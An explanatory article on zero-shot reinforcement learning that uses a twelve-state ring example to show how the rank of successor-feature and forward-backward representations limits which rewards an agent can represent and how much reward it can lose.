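# Which rewards a finite-rank zero-shot reinforcement learning agent can represent, and which states it favours

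## How does an agent trained for all rewards work, and where does its rank limit come from?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent, which is a program that acts in an environment step by step, learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Usually a designer fixes one reward in advance, such as a point for every moment that a simulated robot stays upright, and the agent learns a behaviour, called a policy, for that reward only. Zero-shot reinforcement learning is an attempt to avoid retraining the agent for each new reward. The agent first learns about its environment without any reward. Someone later specifies a reward, and the agent returns a policy for it at once. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) permits only elementary computation at that second stage, with no planning or further learning. Recent papers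 often call such an agent a "behavioral foundation model", a term that *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) applies to agents built on the two methods described below, successor features and forward-backward representations.

Touati and colleagues point out that an agent could trivially handle every reward by listing all possible rewards to some precision and learning a policy for each. The list would be far too long even for a small environment. Successor features and forward-backward representations instead compress each reward into a vector of d numbers and let the policy depend on that vector alone. Rewards with the same vector get the same policy, however much they differ otherwise. The vector may also describe some states in more detail than others. The way the agent builds the vector determines which rewards it can represent and which states it favours.

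### The environment and the reward

A Markov decision process is the standard model of the environment. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule for choosing the action in each state. A reward r assigns a number to each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, which keeps infinite sums of rewards finite. The Q-function gives the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agent starts in s, takes a, and follows π afterwards.

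Q(s, a) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

A policy is optimal if, in every state, it takes the action with the highest value under its own Q-function. The guarantees for both methods depend on this long-known fact.

A ring of 12 states illustrates the definitions. The states are numbered 0 to 11, and state 11 borders state 0. The agent can move left (to the next lower number), stay, or move right. Moves never fail, the discount factor is 0.95, and the training data contain every state equally often. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) uses such a cycle, of any length, as an example. Suppose the reward is 1 in state 0 and 0 elsewhere. The best policy takes the shorter way to state 0 and stays there, so starting k steps away gives a total discounted reward of 0.95^k × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 20 × 0.95^k. In state 3,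 the three actions are then worth 17.15 (left), 16.29 (stay) and 15.48 (right). The differences between actions are small compared with the values themselves, because each wasted step reduces the total by only 5 per cent.

### Separating the environment from the reward

Those three values mix two kinds of knowledge: how moves work on the ring, and where the reward lies. The successor measure M separates them. For a policy π and a starting point (s, a), it gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state, counted from time 0:

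M(s, a, s') = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s')

The Q-function follows by weighting each state's reward by its visits:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s' M(s, a, s') r(s'), or Q = M r for short

M does not contain the reward, so a policy's value for any reward is the sum of the rewards in each state, weighted by the discounted visits in M. On the ring, a policy that starts in state 0 and always moves right visits state 0 at times 0, 12, 24 and so on, which makes 1/(1 − 0.95¹²) = 2.18 discounted visits. State 1 gets 2.07, and the count keeps falling by 5 per cent a step to 1.24 for state 11. The twelve counts add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20, as they do for any policy. If states 0 and 11 each have a reward of 1 and the other states have none, the policy's value is 2.18 + 1.24, or about 3.41 using the unrounded counts.

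Touati and Ollivier count visits to state-action pairs from time 0, while Touati and colleagues count visits to states from the next step on. *P-BFM* (2026), which describes a controller for humanoid robots, also counts visits to states from the next step on. When rewards depend only on the state, the choice of starting time changes an exact Q-value by a factor of γ and the term r(s). Both are the same for every action in a given state, so the ranking of actions doesn't change.

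But each policy has its own M, and the best policy changes with the reward. Even the ring has 3¹² = 531,441 policies that pick one fixed action per state. A zero-shot agent therefore needs a family of policies, each identified by a short index, and a quick way to find the right index for a given reward.

### Successor features: the designer supplies the features

Successor features shorten the list of states to d features. A map φ assigns d numbers to each state, and the successor features ψ are the expected discounted sum of those numbers along the policy's future:

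ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s) · w, then the same weights turn ψ into the Q-function, Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Barreto and colleagues (2017), whose method evaluates a given set of policies on a new reward and combines the best of them. Borsa and colleagues later removed the need for a given set by indexing policies by the weights. Each weight vector z has a policy π_z, which takes the action that maximises ψ(s, a, z) · z, where ψ(·, ·, z) denotes the successor features of π_z.

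A new reward then needs only a linear regression. The agent looks for the z that brings φ(s) · z closest to r(s) in squared error averaged over the data distribution ρ, and the solution is

z = E_ρ[φ φᵀ]⁻¹ E_ρ[φ r]

If r is exactly φ · w and the features are linearly independent, the regression returns z = w. The score ψ(s, a, w) · w is the Q-function of π_w for r, and π_w by definition takes the action with the highest score. π_w is therefore greedy with respect to its own Q-function, so it is optimal for r.

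Suppose the agent on the ring has two features, φ(s) = (cos(2πs/12), sin(2πs/12)), the coordinates of the twelve states on a circle. Let the reward be the cosine, which is 1 in state 0 and falls to −1 in state 6. Regression gives z = (1, 0), and the policy for this z goes to state 0 and stays there. If the agent steps left from state 3 and then follows this policy, it passes through states 2 and 1 to state 0, and its successor features are (18.40, 2.27). Their product with z is 18.40. The product is 17.48 if the agent first stays put for one step and 16.13 if it first moves right, so it correctly moves left.

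The scheme doesn't specify how to choose φ. One feature per state would cover every reward, but the number of features would grow with the number of states, and the approach has no counterpart in a continuous space. An agent also can't learn φ from the defining equation of ψ alone, because φ = ψ = 0 satisfies it, so the features have to come from some other training objective. Touati and colleagues tried ten sources in their 2023 benchmark, from untrained random networks to features that reconstruct the state or predict the next one. Di Ventura and colleagues object that an objective that ignores ψ may not produce features on which ψ is easy to learn. They note that one recent method, TD-JEPA, reduces this problem by training φ and ψ with a single loss.

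### Forward-backward representations: training finds the features

The forward-backward (FB) representation of Touati and Ollivier starts from the successor measure and lets the features fall out of it. It consists of two learned maps, usually neural networks, that each produce d numbers. The forward map F(s, a, z) summarises where the agent goes from s after action a if it then follows policy π_z. The backward map B(s') describes s' as a destination. Training aims at two conditions, for every z:

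M(s, a, s') ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s') ρ(s'), where M belongs to policy π_z

π_z takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z) · z

The inner product F · B represents M divided by ρ, where ρ(s') is the share of state s' in the training data, so it measures visits relative to the data. The definition is circular because F describes the future under a policy that F itself determines. Training handles this by improving F and the policy together, much as ordinary Q-learning does with its value estimates and policy.

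When a reward arrives, the agent compresses it into the task vector

z_r = E_ρ[r B] = Σ_s ρ(s) r(s) B(s)

and follows the policy with that index. In practice it averages r(s) B(s) over sampled states; Touati and colleagues used 10,000 labelled samples for their robot tasks. For a single goal state g the agent can set z = B(g) directly, because scaling a reward up or down does not alter the best policy.

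Suppose that the factorisation is exact. Theorem 2 of Touati and Ollivier then promises an optimal policy for every bounded reward, and its proof takes three lines:

1. For any z, the Q-function of π_z for reward r is M r = Σ_s' F(s, a, z) · B(s') ρ(s') r(s') = F(s, a, z) · z_r.
2. Put z = z_r. The Q-function of the policy π_z with z = z_r is F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.
3. That policy takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, so it is greedy with respect to its own Q-function and therefore optimal.

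Training needs no rewards, since the successor measure obeys a consistency rule of its own. The visits to s' from (s, a) are 1 if s' is the present state and 0 if not, plus γ times the visits to s' from the next state. Write s₁ for the next state and a₁ for the action that π_z takes there. Dividing the rule by ρ(s') gives a target for F · B, and the loss is the average squared distance from that target:

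E[ ( F(s, a, z) · B(s') − γ F̄(s₁, a₁, z) · B̄(s') )² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z) · B(s) ] + constant

The transition (s, a, s₁) and the state s' are independent draws from the data, z is random, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which training treats as fixed. The unknown ρ drops out because it appeared only as a divisor of the "1 if present" term, and averaging over s' drawn from ρ cancels the division, leaving F(s, a, z) · B(s). The second term raises this product for states in the data, and the first keeps neighbouring predictions consistent. Every transition provides a training signal, unlike in goal-reaching tasks, where most steps give no reward. Since s and s' both come from the data, errors are weighted by how often the states involved appear there. Touati and colleagues use B(s₁) instead of B(s) because they count visits from the next step.

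If there are only a few actions, the agent can compute F(s, a, z) · z for each and pick the action with the highest value. Robots have continuous actions, so another network learns to output the best one.

### Where the rank limit enters

The theorem covers every reward, although z_r has only d numbers, but it requires an exact factorisation of M, which is impossible if d is too small. For a given z, M is a table with a row for each (s, a) and a column for each s'. A table of inner products of d-number vectors has rank at most d. On the ring, averaging the rows over the policy's actions gives the matrix (I − γP)⁻¹, where P holds the policy's transition probabilities. This matrix is invertible, so M has rank 12 and no exact factorisation exists for d below 12. At d = 12, one exact factorisation lets B(s) have the entry 12 in position s and zeros elsewhere. The weight ρ(s) = 1/12 cancels the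 12, so z_r is the list of the twelve rewards. The guarantee for all rewards therefore applies on the ring only when z_r is at least as long as that list. Touati and Ollivier, who allow rewards on state-action pairs, prove that an exact solution exists when d is at least the number of states times the number of actions, which would be 36 here. In a continuous space, no finite d is enough for an exact factorisation.

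With a smaller d, the linear map from r to z_r loses information about the reward. On the ring with d = 2, it sends at least a ten-dimensional set of rewards to zero. Touati and Ollivier write, "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0." For example, if B is proportional to the cosine and sine features above, a reward of +1 in even states and −1 in odd ones gives z_r = (0, 0), because the positive and negative terms in E_ρ[r B] cancel. Every action then scores 0, although the best behaviour is to stand still in an even state, for a value of 20. Adding 1,000 times this alternating reward to the reward of 1 in state 0 leaves the task vector unchanged, so the agent still heads for state 0.

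Di Ventura and colleagues write that successor features can handle only the rewards that their given features span, whereas FB can in theory represent any reward. This is right for an exact factorisation. Touati and colleagues had already cautioned that the difference is smaller than it looks, because at finite d both methods guarantee an optimal policy only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. Their caution applies to any FB agent that someone could train on a continuous task. A small d need not mean poor behaviour, however. Touati and Ollivier show that the same two features are enough for an optimal route to every state of a cycle, however long it is.

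### Why FB amounts to successor features on learned features

F and B are not unique. Double every B(s) and halve F, with z rescaled to match, and all the products and policies stay the same. More generally, any invertible d × d matrix applied to B can be undone in F. Training therefore fixes a scale by adding a penalty that pushes B towards

E_ρ[B Bᵀ] = identity

which means that each of the d features has an average square of 1 and that different features are uncorrelated over the data (in the sense that their average product is 0). On the ring the cosine and sine have an average square of 1/2 and an average product of 0, so multiplying both by √2 normalises them. A rotation of the d features remains free. The condition also fixes the squared length of B(s) at d on average over the data, while leaving it free to vary from state to state. The 2023 implementation of Touati and colleagues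 removes that freedom too: its network scales every B(s) to length √d.

Normalisation makes the kinship with successor features plain. Hold B fixed and ask which F best fits the successor measure. For each (s, a, z) this is a regression of M/ρ on the d features in B, with states weighted by ρ. Its solution is

F(s, a, z) = E_ρ[B Bᵀ]⁻¹ Σ_s' M(s, a, s') B(s')

The sum on the right is the expected discounted sum of future values of B, or the successor features of B. When B is normalised, the inverse matrix disappears and F equals these successor features. The regression for the successor-feature task vector also simplifies, from E_ρ[B Bᵀ]⁻¹ E_ρ[B r] to E_ρ[B r], the FB task vector. Touati and Ollivier prove the result when F is flexible enough to reach this optimum and the data cover every state, even if the factorisation is not exact. For a reward outside the span of B, the agent therefore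 behaves optimally for the closest reward inside the span.

At finite d, the two methods use a feature map in the same way but obtain it differently. FB learns features that help F · B approximate the successor measures M of many policies at once. These features cannot collapse to zero, as φ can, because F = B = 0 does not reproduce M.

The equivalence also matters when computing z_r from new samples, because the simple average of r B is correct only if the samples follow the training distribution ρ. Otherwise, the average corresponds to the reward multiplied by the ratio of the new distribution to ρ, so states overrepresented in the new samples seem more rewarding than they are. Touati and Ollivier suggest regressing r on B over the new samples and multiplying the weights by E_ρ[B Bᵀ] from training. If B is normalised, the weights are already the task vector.

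### How large d is in practice

Touati and colleagues' 2023 benchmark set d to 50 for three simulated robots and 100 for a maze. The robots' states consist of 17, 24 and 78 numbers, so their task vectors are about as long as the description of a single state. Newer systems use more dimensions. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses 512 for every method in its main comparison, and tries between 64 and 1,024 for its own method in a separate comparison. For a simulated humanoid it uses 256, following FB-CPR, a 2025 variant of FB that keeps the learned behaviour close to recorded motions. *BFM-Zero* (2025), which controls humanoid robots, also builds on FB-CPR.

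According to Touati and Ollivier, the computation the FB algorithm needs grows only in proportion to d. In practice, the capacity of the networks limits how large d can be. Raising d from 50 to 512 gives the family of exactly representable rewards about ten times as many dimensions. But a humanoid's posture varies continuously, so the rewards on its states form an infinite-dimensional space.

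## Which rewards can the agent represent, and what does it do with the rest?

Touati and Ollivier proved that an agent given a reward outside the span acts optimally for the projected reward, which is the closest reward inside the span. How well it does on the real task depends on where the two rewards differ.

### The projection result

Let C stand for the matrix E_ρ[B Bᵀ], which is the identity if B is normalised. Suppose that training has found the F that best fits the successor measure M for a given B. By the regression formula for F, C F(s, a, z) then equals Σ_s' M(s, a, s') B(s'), where M belongs to π_z. The proof takes four steps:

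1. The least-squares fit of r on the features is the projected reward r_B(s) = B(s) · w, with w = C⁻¹ z_r.
2. The leftover r − r_B has an average product of 0 with every feature. So r and r_B have the same task vector, z_r = C w.
3. The agent's score for an action is F(s, a, z_r) · z_r = (C F(s, a, z_r)) · w = Σ_s' M(s, a, s') B(s') · w = Σ_s' M(s, a, s') r_B(s').
4. That last sum is the Q-function of π_z, with z = z_r, for the reward r_B. The policy takes the action with the highest score, so it is greedy with respect to its own Q-function and therefore optimal for r_B.

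If r lies in the span of the features, r_B equals r and the agent solves the real task. If r has an average product of 0 with every feature, like the alternating reward on the ring, r_B is 0 everywhere.

The result rests on these assumptions:

- The data cover every state.
- F is the best fit for the given B. Touati and Ollivier assume a model flexible enough to make any small change to F, which in a continuous space takes infinitely many parameters.
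- The policy takes exactly the highest-scoring action. A robot's action network only approximates this.
- The reward is bounded, and z_r is its exact average product with B over the training distribution.

On a finite set of states, a suitable F exists for any B with linearly independent features. For each z, F can be computed by regression from an optimal policy for the reward B(s) · C⁻¹z. The result therefore holds even if B is a poor set of features, but the projected reward is then a poor substitute for the real one.

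Projection can even help when labelled rewards are scarce. Touati and Ollivier point out that, given a sample of N rewards, an agent with a perfect F and B would return the best policy for a reward that is zero everywhere except in the N sampled states. A smaller d smooths the sample, much as fitting a line smooths noisy points.

### Rewards, values and actions

An agent can misrepresent a reward badly and still act optimally, because three achievements are easy to run together:

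- representing the reward, which means r_B = r;
- predicting its Q-function, which means that the score F(s, a, z_r) · z_r equals the value that the policy really earns;
- choosing the right actions, which only means that the highest-scoring action in each state is a best action.

The error in the predicted values is M(r − r_B), the discounted sum of leftover rewards along the agent's path. Its size depends on both the path and the leftover. On the ring, suppose the leftover is +1 in even states and −1 in odd ones. A policy that moves at every step receives alternating signs, which mostly cancel, so its value shifts by only 0.51. A constant leftover of 1 shifts every value by 20.

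But the constant leftover does not affect which action the agent chooses, because it shifts the value of every action by the same amount. Touati and Ollivier use this in a more general version of their theorem, which adds to F · B a term that may depend on the state, on z and on the destination, but not on the action. The policy remains optimal, and the rank-d limit applies only to differences between actions.

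### One goal on the ring

Give the agent on the ring the cosine and sine features φ again, for which C is half the identity. A reward of 1 in state g and 0 elsewhere has the task vector φ(g)/12, and w is φ(g)/6. The projected reward is

r_B(s) = (1/6) cos(2π(s − g)/12)

The spike has become a wave around the ring, with a value of 1/6 at the goal, 0 three steps away and −1/6 opposite the goal. The wave's average square is only a sixth of the spike's, so the reward is well outside the span.

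The policy is still right. The wave has a single peak at g and falls steadily with distance from it. Taking the shorter way to g and staying there keeps the agent at least as close to g at every moment as any other policy could, so the agent collects the most reward from the wave. The same behaviour is optimal for the spike. Touati and colleagues give the same example for successor features.

The predicted values, however, are far too low. With the goal at state 0 and the agent in state 3, the predicted values for moving left, staying and moving right are 3.07, 2.91 and 2.69, while the true values are 17.15, 16.29 and 15.48. The order is correct, but each prediction is less than a fifth of its true value.

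Touati and Ollivier get the right actions from an even cruder F, which contains information about only the next step. They set F(s, a, z) to the features of the state reached by taking action a in s. Its product with φ(g) is the cosine of the angle between that state and the goal, so the best action is the one that brings the agent closer to the goal. The construction extends to an n-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, where 2n features are enough for the agent to reach every state.

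### Two goals on the ring

The results for two goals below come from direct calculation, not from a published source. The calculation uses only a few cosines and powers of 0.95.

If states 0 and 6 each carry a reward of 1, their features, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), cancel, and the projected reward is exactly zero. Every action then gets a score of 0, although an agent in state 5 could earn 19 by stepping to state 6 and staying there. In practice the agent would estimate the task vector from sampled states, and the two goals would rarely turn up equally often, which would leave a small nonzero vector. Since only the vector's direction affects the policy, the agent would walk to whichever goal was sampled more often, even when it starts right beside the other.

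If the reward in state 6 drops to 0.9, the projected reward becomes (1/60) cos(2πs/12), which has a very small amplitude and peaks at state 0. From state 5, the agent takes five steps to state 0 and earns 20 × 0.95⁵ = 15.48. Moving one step to state 6 and staying there would earn 0.9 × 20 × 0.95 = 17.10. From state 6, the agent gives up a reward of 0.9 per step to go to state 0, and earns 15.60 instead of the 18 it would earn by staying. It chooses wrongly only in states 5, 6 and 7, since going to state 0 is best from the other nine.

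A worse case is a reward of 1 in each of states 0 and 4. Their features add up to (1/2, √3/2), the features of state 2. The task vector is therefore the same as for a single reward in state 2, so the agent walks to state 2, between the two rewarded states, and stays there without earning any reward.

The table gives the values for an agent that starts in state 5.

| Reward | Projected reward | Predicted value | Value the agent earns | Best possible value |
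|---|---|---|---|---|
| cosine, peak at 0 | the same cosine | 15.27 | 15.27 | 15.27 |
| the same cosine plus 5 in every state | the cosine alone | 15.27 | 115.27 | 115.27 |
| 1 in state 0 | 1/6 of the cosine | 2.54 | 15.48 | 15.48 |
| 1 in state 0, 0.9 in state 6 | 1/60 of the cosine | 0.25 | 15.48 | 17.10 |
| 1 in states 0 and 4 | 1/6 of a cosine with its peak at 2 | 3.07 | 0.95 | 19.00 |
| 1 in states 0 and 6 | zero | 0 | depends on how ties fall | 19.00 |

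The predicted value does not indicate how well the agent will do. It is much too low for the single goal, where the agent is optimal, and too high for the goals in states 0 and 4, where the agent collects one reward in passing and then gets no more.

All the failures occur because any weighted sum of these two features is a single wave. For any reward that leaves a non-zero task vector, the agent can only walk to the wave's peak, at one of twelve states, and stay there. This works perfectly for single goals but rules out a policy as simple as "go to the nearer of two goals". Two more features, cos(4πs/12) and sin(4πs/12), add a wave with two peaks. With them, the agent in state 5 steps to state 6 both when the opposite goals have equal rewards and when state 6 is worth 0.9.

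Touati and Ollivier used many more than two features and got an agent to go to the nearer of two goals. They set z to the sum of the goals' backward embeddings, B(g₀) + B(g₁), and showed successful paths in two mazes and in the video game Ms. Pacman. They also steered the agent around forbidden places by subtracting a multiple of each place's backward embedding from z. These are example paths, not success rates, so they show that the agent can do such tasks but not how often it succeeds.

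### Why plain coordinates fail in a maze

The position (x, y) is a poor pair of features for a two-dimensional maze, even though it describes the state completely. In the benchmark of Touati and colleagues, agents had to reach 20 goals in a maze. Successor features from encoders, such as a network trained to reconstruct the state, did not produce good policies there, while FB and several methods based on the main patterns of movement in the data did. Touati and colleagues believe this was because (x, y) was already a good description of the state, which left the encoders nothing to improve. They add that successor features on (x, y) cannot solve the task, because no reward of the form ax + by represents reaching a goal.

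The projection result shows that such an agent instead pursues a reward of the form ax + by, which is a tilted plane. In an open square, the plane's highest point lies at a corner or along an edge, so the agent heads for the boundary wherever the goal is. The cosine and sine on the ring don't have this problem because their weighted sum can peak at any state.

An agent can miss a goal even when the span contains a reward that peaks there. Consider a straight track from −1 to 1 with uniform data, the two features x and x², and a goal at 0.3. The reward 0.6x − x² lies in the span and peaks at 0.3. But if the task is given as a spike at 0.3, the agent uses the reward in the span that is closest to the spike in squared error, whether or not it produces the desired behaviour. That reward is proportional to 0.9x + 0.45x², which rises all the way to x = 1, so the agent walks past the goal to the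 end of the track. A user who asked for 0.6x − x² directly would get an agent that stops at the goal, so how a task is specified can matter as much as the features.

In principle, coordinates contain enough information to reach every goal. Touati and Ollivier show that if B gives every state a different nonzero vector, some F selects optimal actions for every goal g. One such F equals B(g) for the best action and −B(g) for all others. But they could not show that training ever finds such an F. For plain coordinates, the projection result rules this out whenever training produces the F that best fits the successor measure, because that F leads the agent to the boundary.

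### Learning B on chosen variables

Touati and Ollivier suggest three ways to address the limits of a d-dimensional span: increasing d, using prior knowledge about the rewards, and fine-tuning the Q-function once real rewards arrive. Prior knowledge can be supplied through the input of B. Fine-tuning involves further learning, so a fine-tuned agent is no longer zero-shot.

If a designer knows that future rewards will depend only on some part g of the state, such as the agent's position, B can take g as its input instead of the full state. F still takes the full state, because the best action may depend on all of it. F · B then approximates the discounted time the agent will spend at each value of g, relative to the data. If the factorisation is exact, the agent is optimal for every reward that is a function of g, including nonlinear ones.

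Feeding g into a network with d outputs differs from using g itself as the features. In the maze, the two numbers x and y fail as features, but a network that takes them as inputs can produce waves, bumps or any other function of position. At finite d, the agent can still represent only rewards that are weighted sums of the d outputs. But those outputs only have to cover functions of g, a much smaller space than functions of the whole state.

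In Touati and Ollivier's Ms. Pacman experiment, giving B only part of the state made the space of rewards much smaller. The state consists of four 84 × 84 screen images, or 28,224 numbers. F receives all of them because the agent has to avoid monsters, but B receives only the agent's position. The agent can reach 148 positions, so all rewards on position form a 148-dimensional space, and about 100 features were enough for navigation. The success rate rose with the number of features, d. At the best d, it matched that of an agent trained specifically to reach goals with hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever it ended. Without that technique, the goal-reaching agent did not learn the game.

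But the agent can no longer represent rewards that depend on something outside g. The task vector is the average of r(s) B(g), and all states with the same g share the same B(g), so the result is the same as if each state's reward were the average reward over all data states with that g. Suppose a second walker moves on the ring, giving 144 joint states, and B receives only the first walker's position. Twelve features are enough to represent every reward on that position, whereas rewards on the joint state would need 144. But a reward of 1 for being in the same state as the second walker averages to 1/12 at every position under uniform data, and this constant reward gives the agent no reason to follow the second walker. The method therefore works only if the designer picks the right variables before training. Touati and colleagues expect that large problems will need some prior of this kind.

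### Letting later features depend on earlier ones

The task vector of the standard agent is linear in the reward. Every reward meets the same d features, even if a rough first look would show that only one corner of the environment matters. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, remove this restriction. They split z and B into blocks and compute the blocks in order:

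z₁ = E_ρ[r(s) B₁(s)]

z₂ = E_ρ[r(s) B₂(s, z₁)]

and so on, with each block of features depending on the blocks of z before it. Such features are called auto-regressive. The first block locates the reward roughly, and the next can use features suited to that region. On the ring, B₁ could be the cosine and sine. When z₁ is zero, as it is for equal goals in states 0 and 6, B₂ could be the wave with two peaks. When z₁ points clearly at one state, B₂ could contain features that vary sharply near that state.

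The successor measure M of π_z now factors as F(s, a, z) · B(s', z) ρ(s'), so B can differ from policy to policy. This makes M easier to fit, especially when γ is close to 1. M is then dominated by the states where the policy spends its time in the long run, and the standard FB representation has to describe these long-run distributions for all policies with the same d features.

The same optimality proof applies. If the factorisation is exact, the Q-function of π_z for r is F(s, a, z) · E_ρ[r B(s, z)]. This equals F(s, a, z) · z whenever z = E_ρ[r B(s, z)], and the policy is then greedy with respect to its own Q-function. Although z appears on both sides of this condition, the agent can solve it one block at a time, because each block depends only on earlier ones.

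With two blocks, the agent represents exactly the rewards of the form z₁ · B₁(s) + z₂ · B₂(s, z₁). This family is curved, whereas the standard one is flat, but it still has only d free numbers. Cetin and colleagues also prove that two blocks can approximate any continuous encoding of rewards into task vectors that sends the zero reward to zero, but their proof gives B₁ one feature per state, so z₁ lists the reward at every state. Two blocks give the agent more freedom over which rewards share a task vector, but any continuous map from a space of more than d dimensions into d numbers must still give some different rewards the same vector.

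The extra freedom has several drawbacks. In the standard FB representation, F(s, a, z) · z_r is the value of any policy π_z for any reward r, so the agent can compare a set of policies on a new reward. With auto-regressive features, the formula holds only for the policy whose z is the task vector of r. The task vector for a sum of rewards is also no longer the sum of their task vectors, so a user can't combine goals or mark forbidden places by adding and subtracting embeddings. Training becomes noisier and slower because F and B must use the same z. Cetin and colleagues therefore used a single z for each batch of data, instead of the many used in the standard method. Standard FB performed only slightly worse under the same restriction, so this drawback seems small.

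They did not compare their method with choosing the input variables of B, though the two can be combined. They contrast their method with that of Frans and colleagues (2024), who train an encoder and a set of policies on a mixture of random rewards. That encoding is also nonlinear, but it depends on the designer's choice of random rewards, and its features do not depend on the environment's dynamics.

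Auto-regressive features gave modest gains in tests. The clearest test used a simulated robot arm called Jaco, which had to move its gripper to eight target positions, four in the corners of its workspace and four chosen at random. Cetin and colleagues trained each method five times, with d set to 64, 128 and 256. They first improved how the agent learns its policy by using advantage weighting, in which the policy copies actions from the data and gives more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage. At the best dimension, 128, this and related changes more than doubled the score of standard FB. Adding auto-regressive features in four blocks then raised the score by about 15 per cent. On simulated walking and running robots, the features helped slightly with tasks that had not shaped the training data, except on the humanoid, but gave no gain when the data came from undirected exploration.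 On nine standard locomotion datasets, the total score was 719.5 with auto-regressive features and 696.2 without, a difference within the margin of error.

Cetin and colleagues call the small effect surprising, given how many more rewards the agent can represent in theory. They suggest that the range of representable rewards may not be the main limit in these environments, and that poor exploration in the data or the simplicity of the tasks may matter more. The large gain from better policy learning fits this explanation. But the arm had only one target at a time, and the ring agent solves single-target tasks perfectly with two features. Two distant goals of nearly equal worth would be a harder test of the linear encoding.

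## How much can the agent lose on a reward outside its span?

With two features, the agent on the ring loses no reward when only one state is rewarded, but nearly all of it when states 0 and 4 both are. Two published results on the size of such losses seem to conflict, but both are correct. Touati and Ollivier prove that the agent loses little on any reward if the error in the factorisation of M is small. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large if d is too small. Neither result establishes how much reward the agent actually loses.

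### The bound for a small factorisation error

Take a reward r and its task vector z_r. For each starting pair (s, a), average the absolute gap between F(s, a, z_r) · B(s') and M(s, a, s')/ρ(s') over destinations s' drawn from the data. If this average is at most ε for every starting pair, then the agent falls short of the best possible value by at most

3 ε max|r| / (1 − γ)

A short argument shows where the terms come from:

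1. The predicted value F · z_r differs from the policy's true value by the average of gap times reward, which is at most δ = ε max|r|.
2. The agent picks the action with the highest prediction. Two predictions can each be wrong by δ, so the chosen action is at most 2δ worse than the best one, if the agent then continues with its own policy.
3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of the mistakes is at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

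This gives a factor of 2, while Touati and Ollivier state the bound with a 3.

The average is over destinations only, so the gap has to be small from every starting pair and for the task vector of the reward in question. Training only minimises the squared gap averaged over starting pairs and random task vectors. Even when the training loss is low, ε can therefore be large for an unusual reward or a rarely visited starting pair.

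The bound is also informative only when ε is below 1/3, because no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ) if rewards lie between 0 and 1. F · B has to match M/ρ, which averages 1/(1 − γ) over the data. On the ring that average is 20, so the bound is informative only if the average error is below 1.7 per cent of it. With a discount factor of 0.98, which Zheng and colleagues use for simulated robots, the error must be below 0.7 per cent.

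Low-rank agents are far from this. Suppose the two-feature agent stands on its goal in state 0. M/ρ is 240 at state 0 and zero elsewhere, and the best fit with a cosine and a sine is 40 cos(2πs/12). The average gap is 38, so the bound allows a loss of about 2,300, but the true loss is zero. Even when the agent has eleven features and lacks only the pattern that alternates between +1 and −1, the gap is 20 and the bound allows a loss of 1,200, although the agent still reaches every single goal optimally.

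A continuous space can be worse, because an agent that stands still there spends all its time at one point, and no ordinary function F · B can match that in this average, whatever the rank. Touati and Ollivier also prove versions of the bound for other measures of the error. The bound does establish that the loss shrinks in proportion to ε as the factorisation becomes exact, which is a good reason to train on this objective.

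### What the rank conditions prove

M has full rank in every finite environment, so an exact factorisation is impossible when d is smaller than the number of rows in M, which is 12 on the ring. Zheng and colleagues work with state-action pairs and multiply M by 1 − γ, which does not change its rank. They prove that an exact factorisation needs at least as many features as there are pairs, a number that Touati and Ollivier had shown to be enough. B must also have full rank, and the same B has to fit the successor measures of all policies at once.

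Their second result concerns any smaller d, for which some non-zero reward has a task vector of zero. The agent then predicts a value of zero for every action. The optimal Q-function equals the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so it can't be zero everywhere unless the reward is, and the prediction must be wrong somewhere. Multiplying the reward by a thousand leaves the task vector at zero but makes the error a thousand times larger, so the error has no upper bound.

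The error can be "arbitrarily large" only because the reward can be. For a reward with a task vector of zero, the error is at most max|r|/(1 − γ), which on the ring is 20 times the largest absolute reward. Any method that compresses rewards linearly and gets one value wrong also has an unbounded error, because scaling up the reward scales up the error by the same factor.

A wrong Q-function does not imply a wrong policy either. Zheng and colleagues write only that the policy "may not be optimal". The ring provides a counterexample, which comes from direct calculation and not from their paper. If the agent has eleven features that span every reward with an average of zero, the projected reward differs from the real one only by a constant. The agent is therefore optimal for every reward, even though d is below 12. Its predicted values are still off by 20,000 when the reward is a constant 1,000.

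With ten features, however, the agent's policy must be suboptimal for some rewards. The rewards with a task vector of zero include a non-constant reward, n. Its negative, −n, also has a task vector of zero, so the agent follows the same policy for both. A policy that is best for −n is worst for n, so it can be best for both only if all policies earn the same. That is false for any non-constant reward on the ring.

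The loss can be close to the maximum, too. The two-feature agent assigns a task vector of zero to the alternating reward, n. From any state, the best policy for n earns 38 more than the worst. Whatever single policy the agent follows, its losses on n and −n add up to 38, so it loses at least 19 on one of them. The rewards are only +1 and −1, so no rescaling is involved. Zheng and colleagues' warning is right in substance, but their corollary about Q-values doesn't support it.

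For a particular reward, the leftover that the projection discards gives a more useful limit. Suppose that the agent is optimal for the projected reward, as it is when F is the best fit. Over any path, the discounted leftovers add up to something between their minimum and their maximum, each divided by 1 − γ. The agent can therefore lose at most

(largest leftover − smallest leftover) / (1 − γ)

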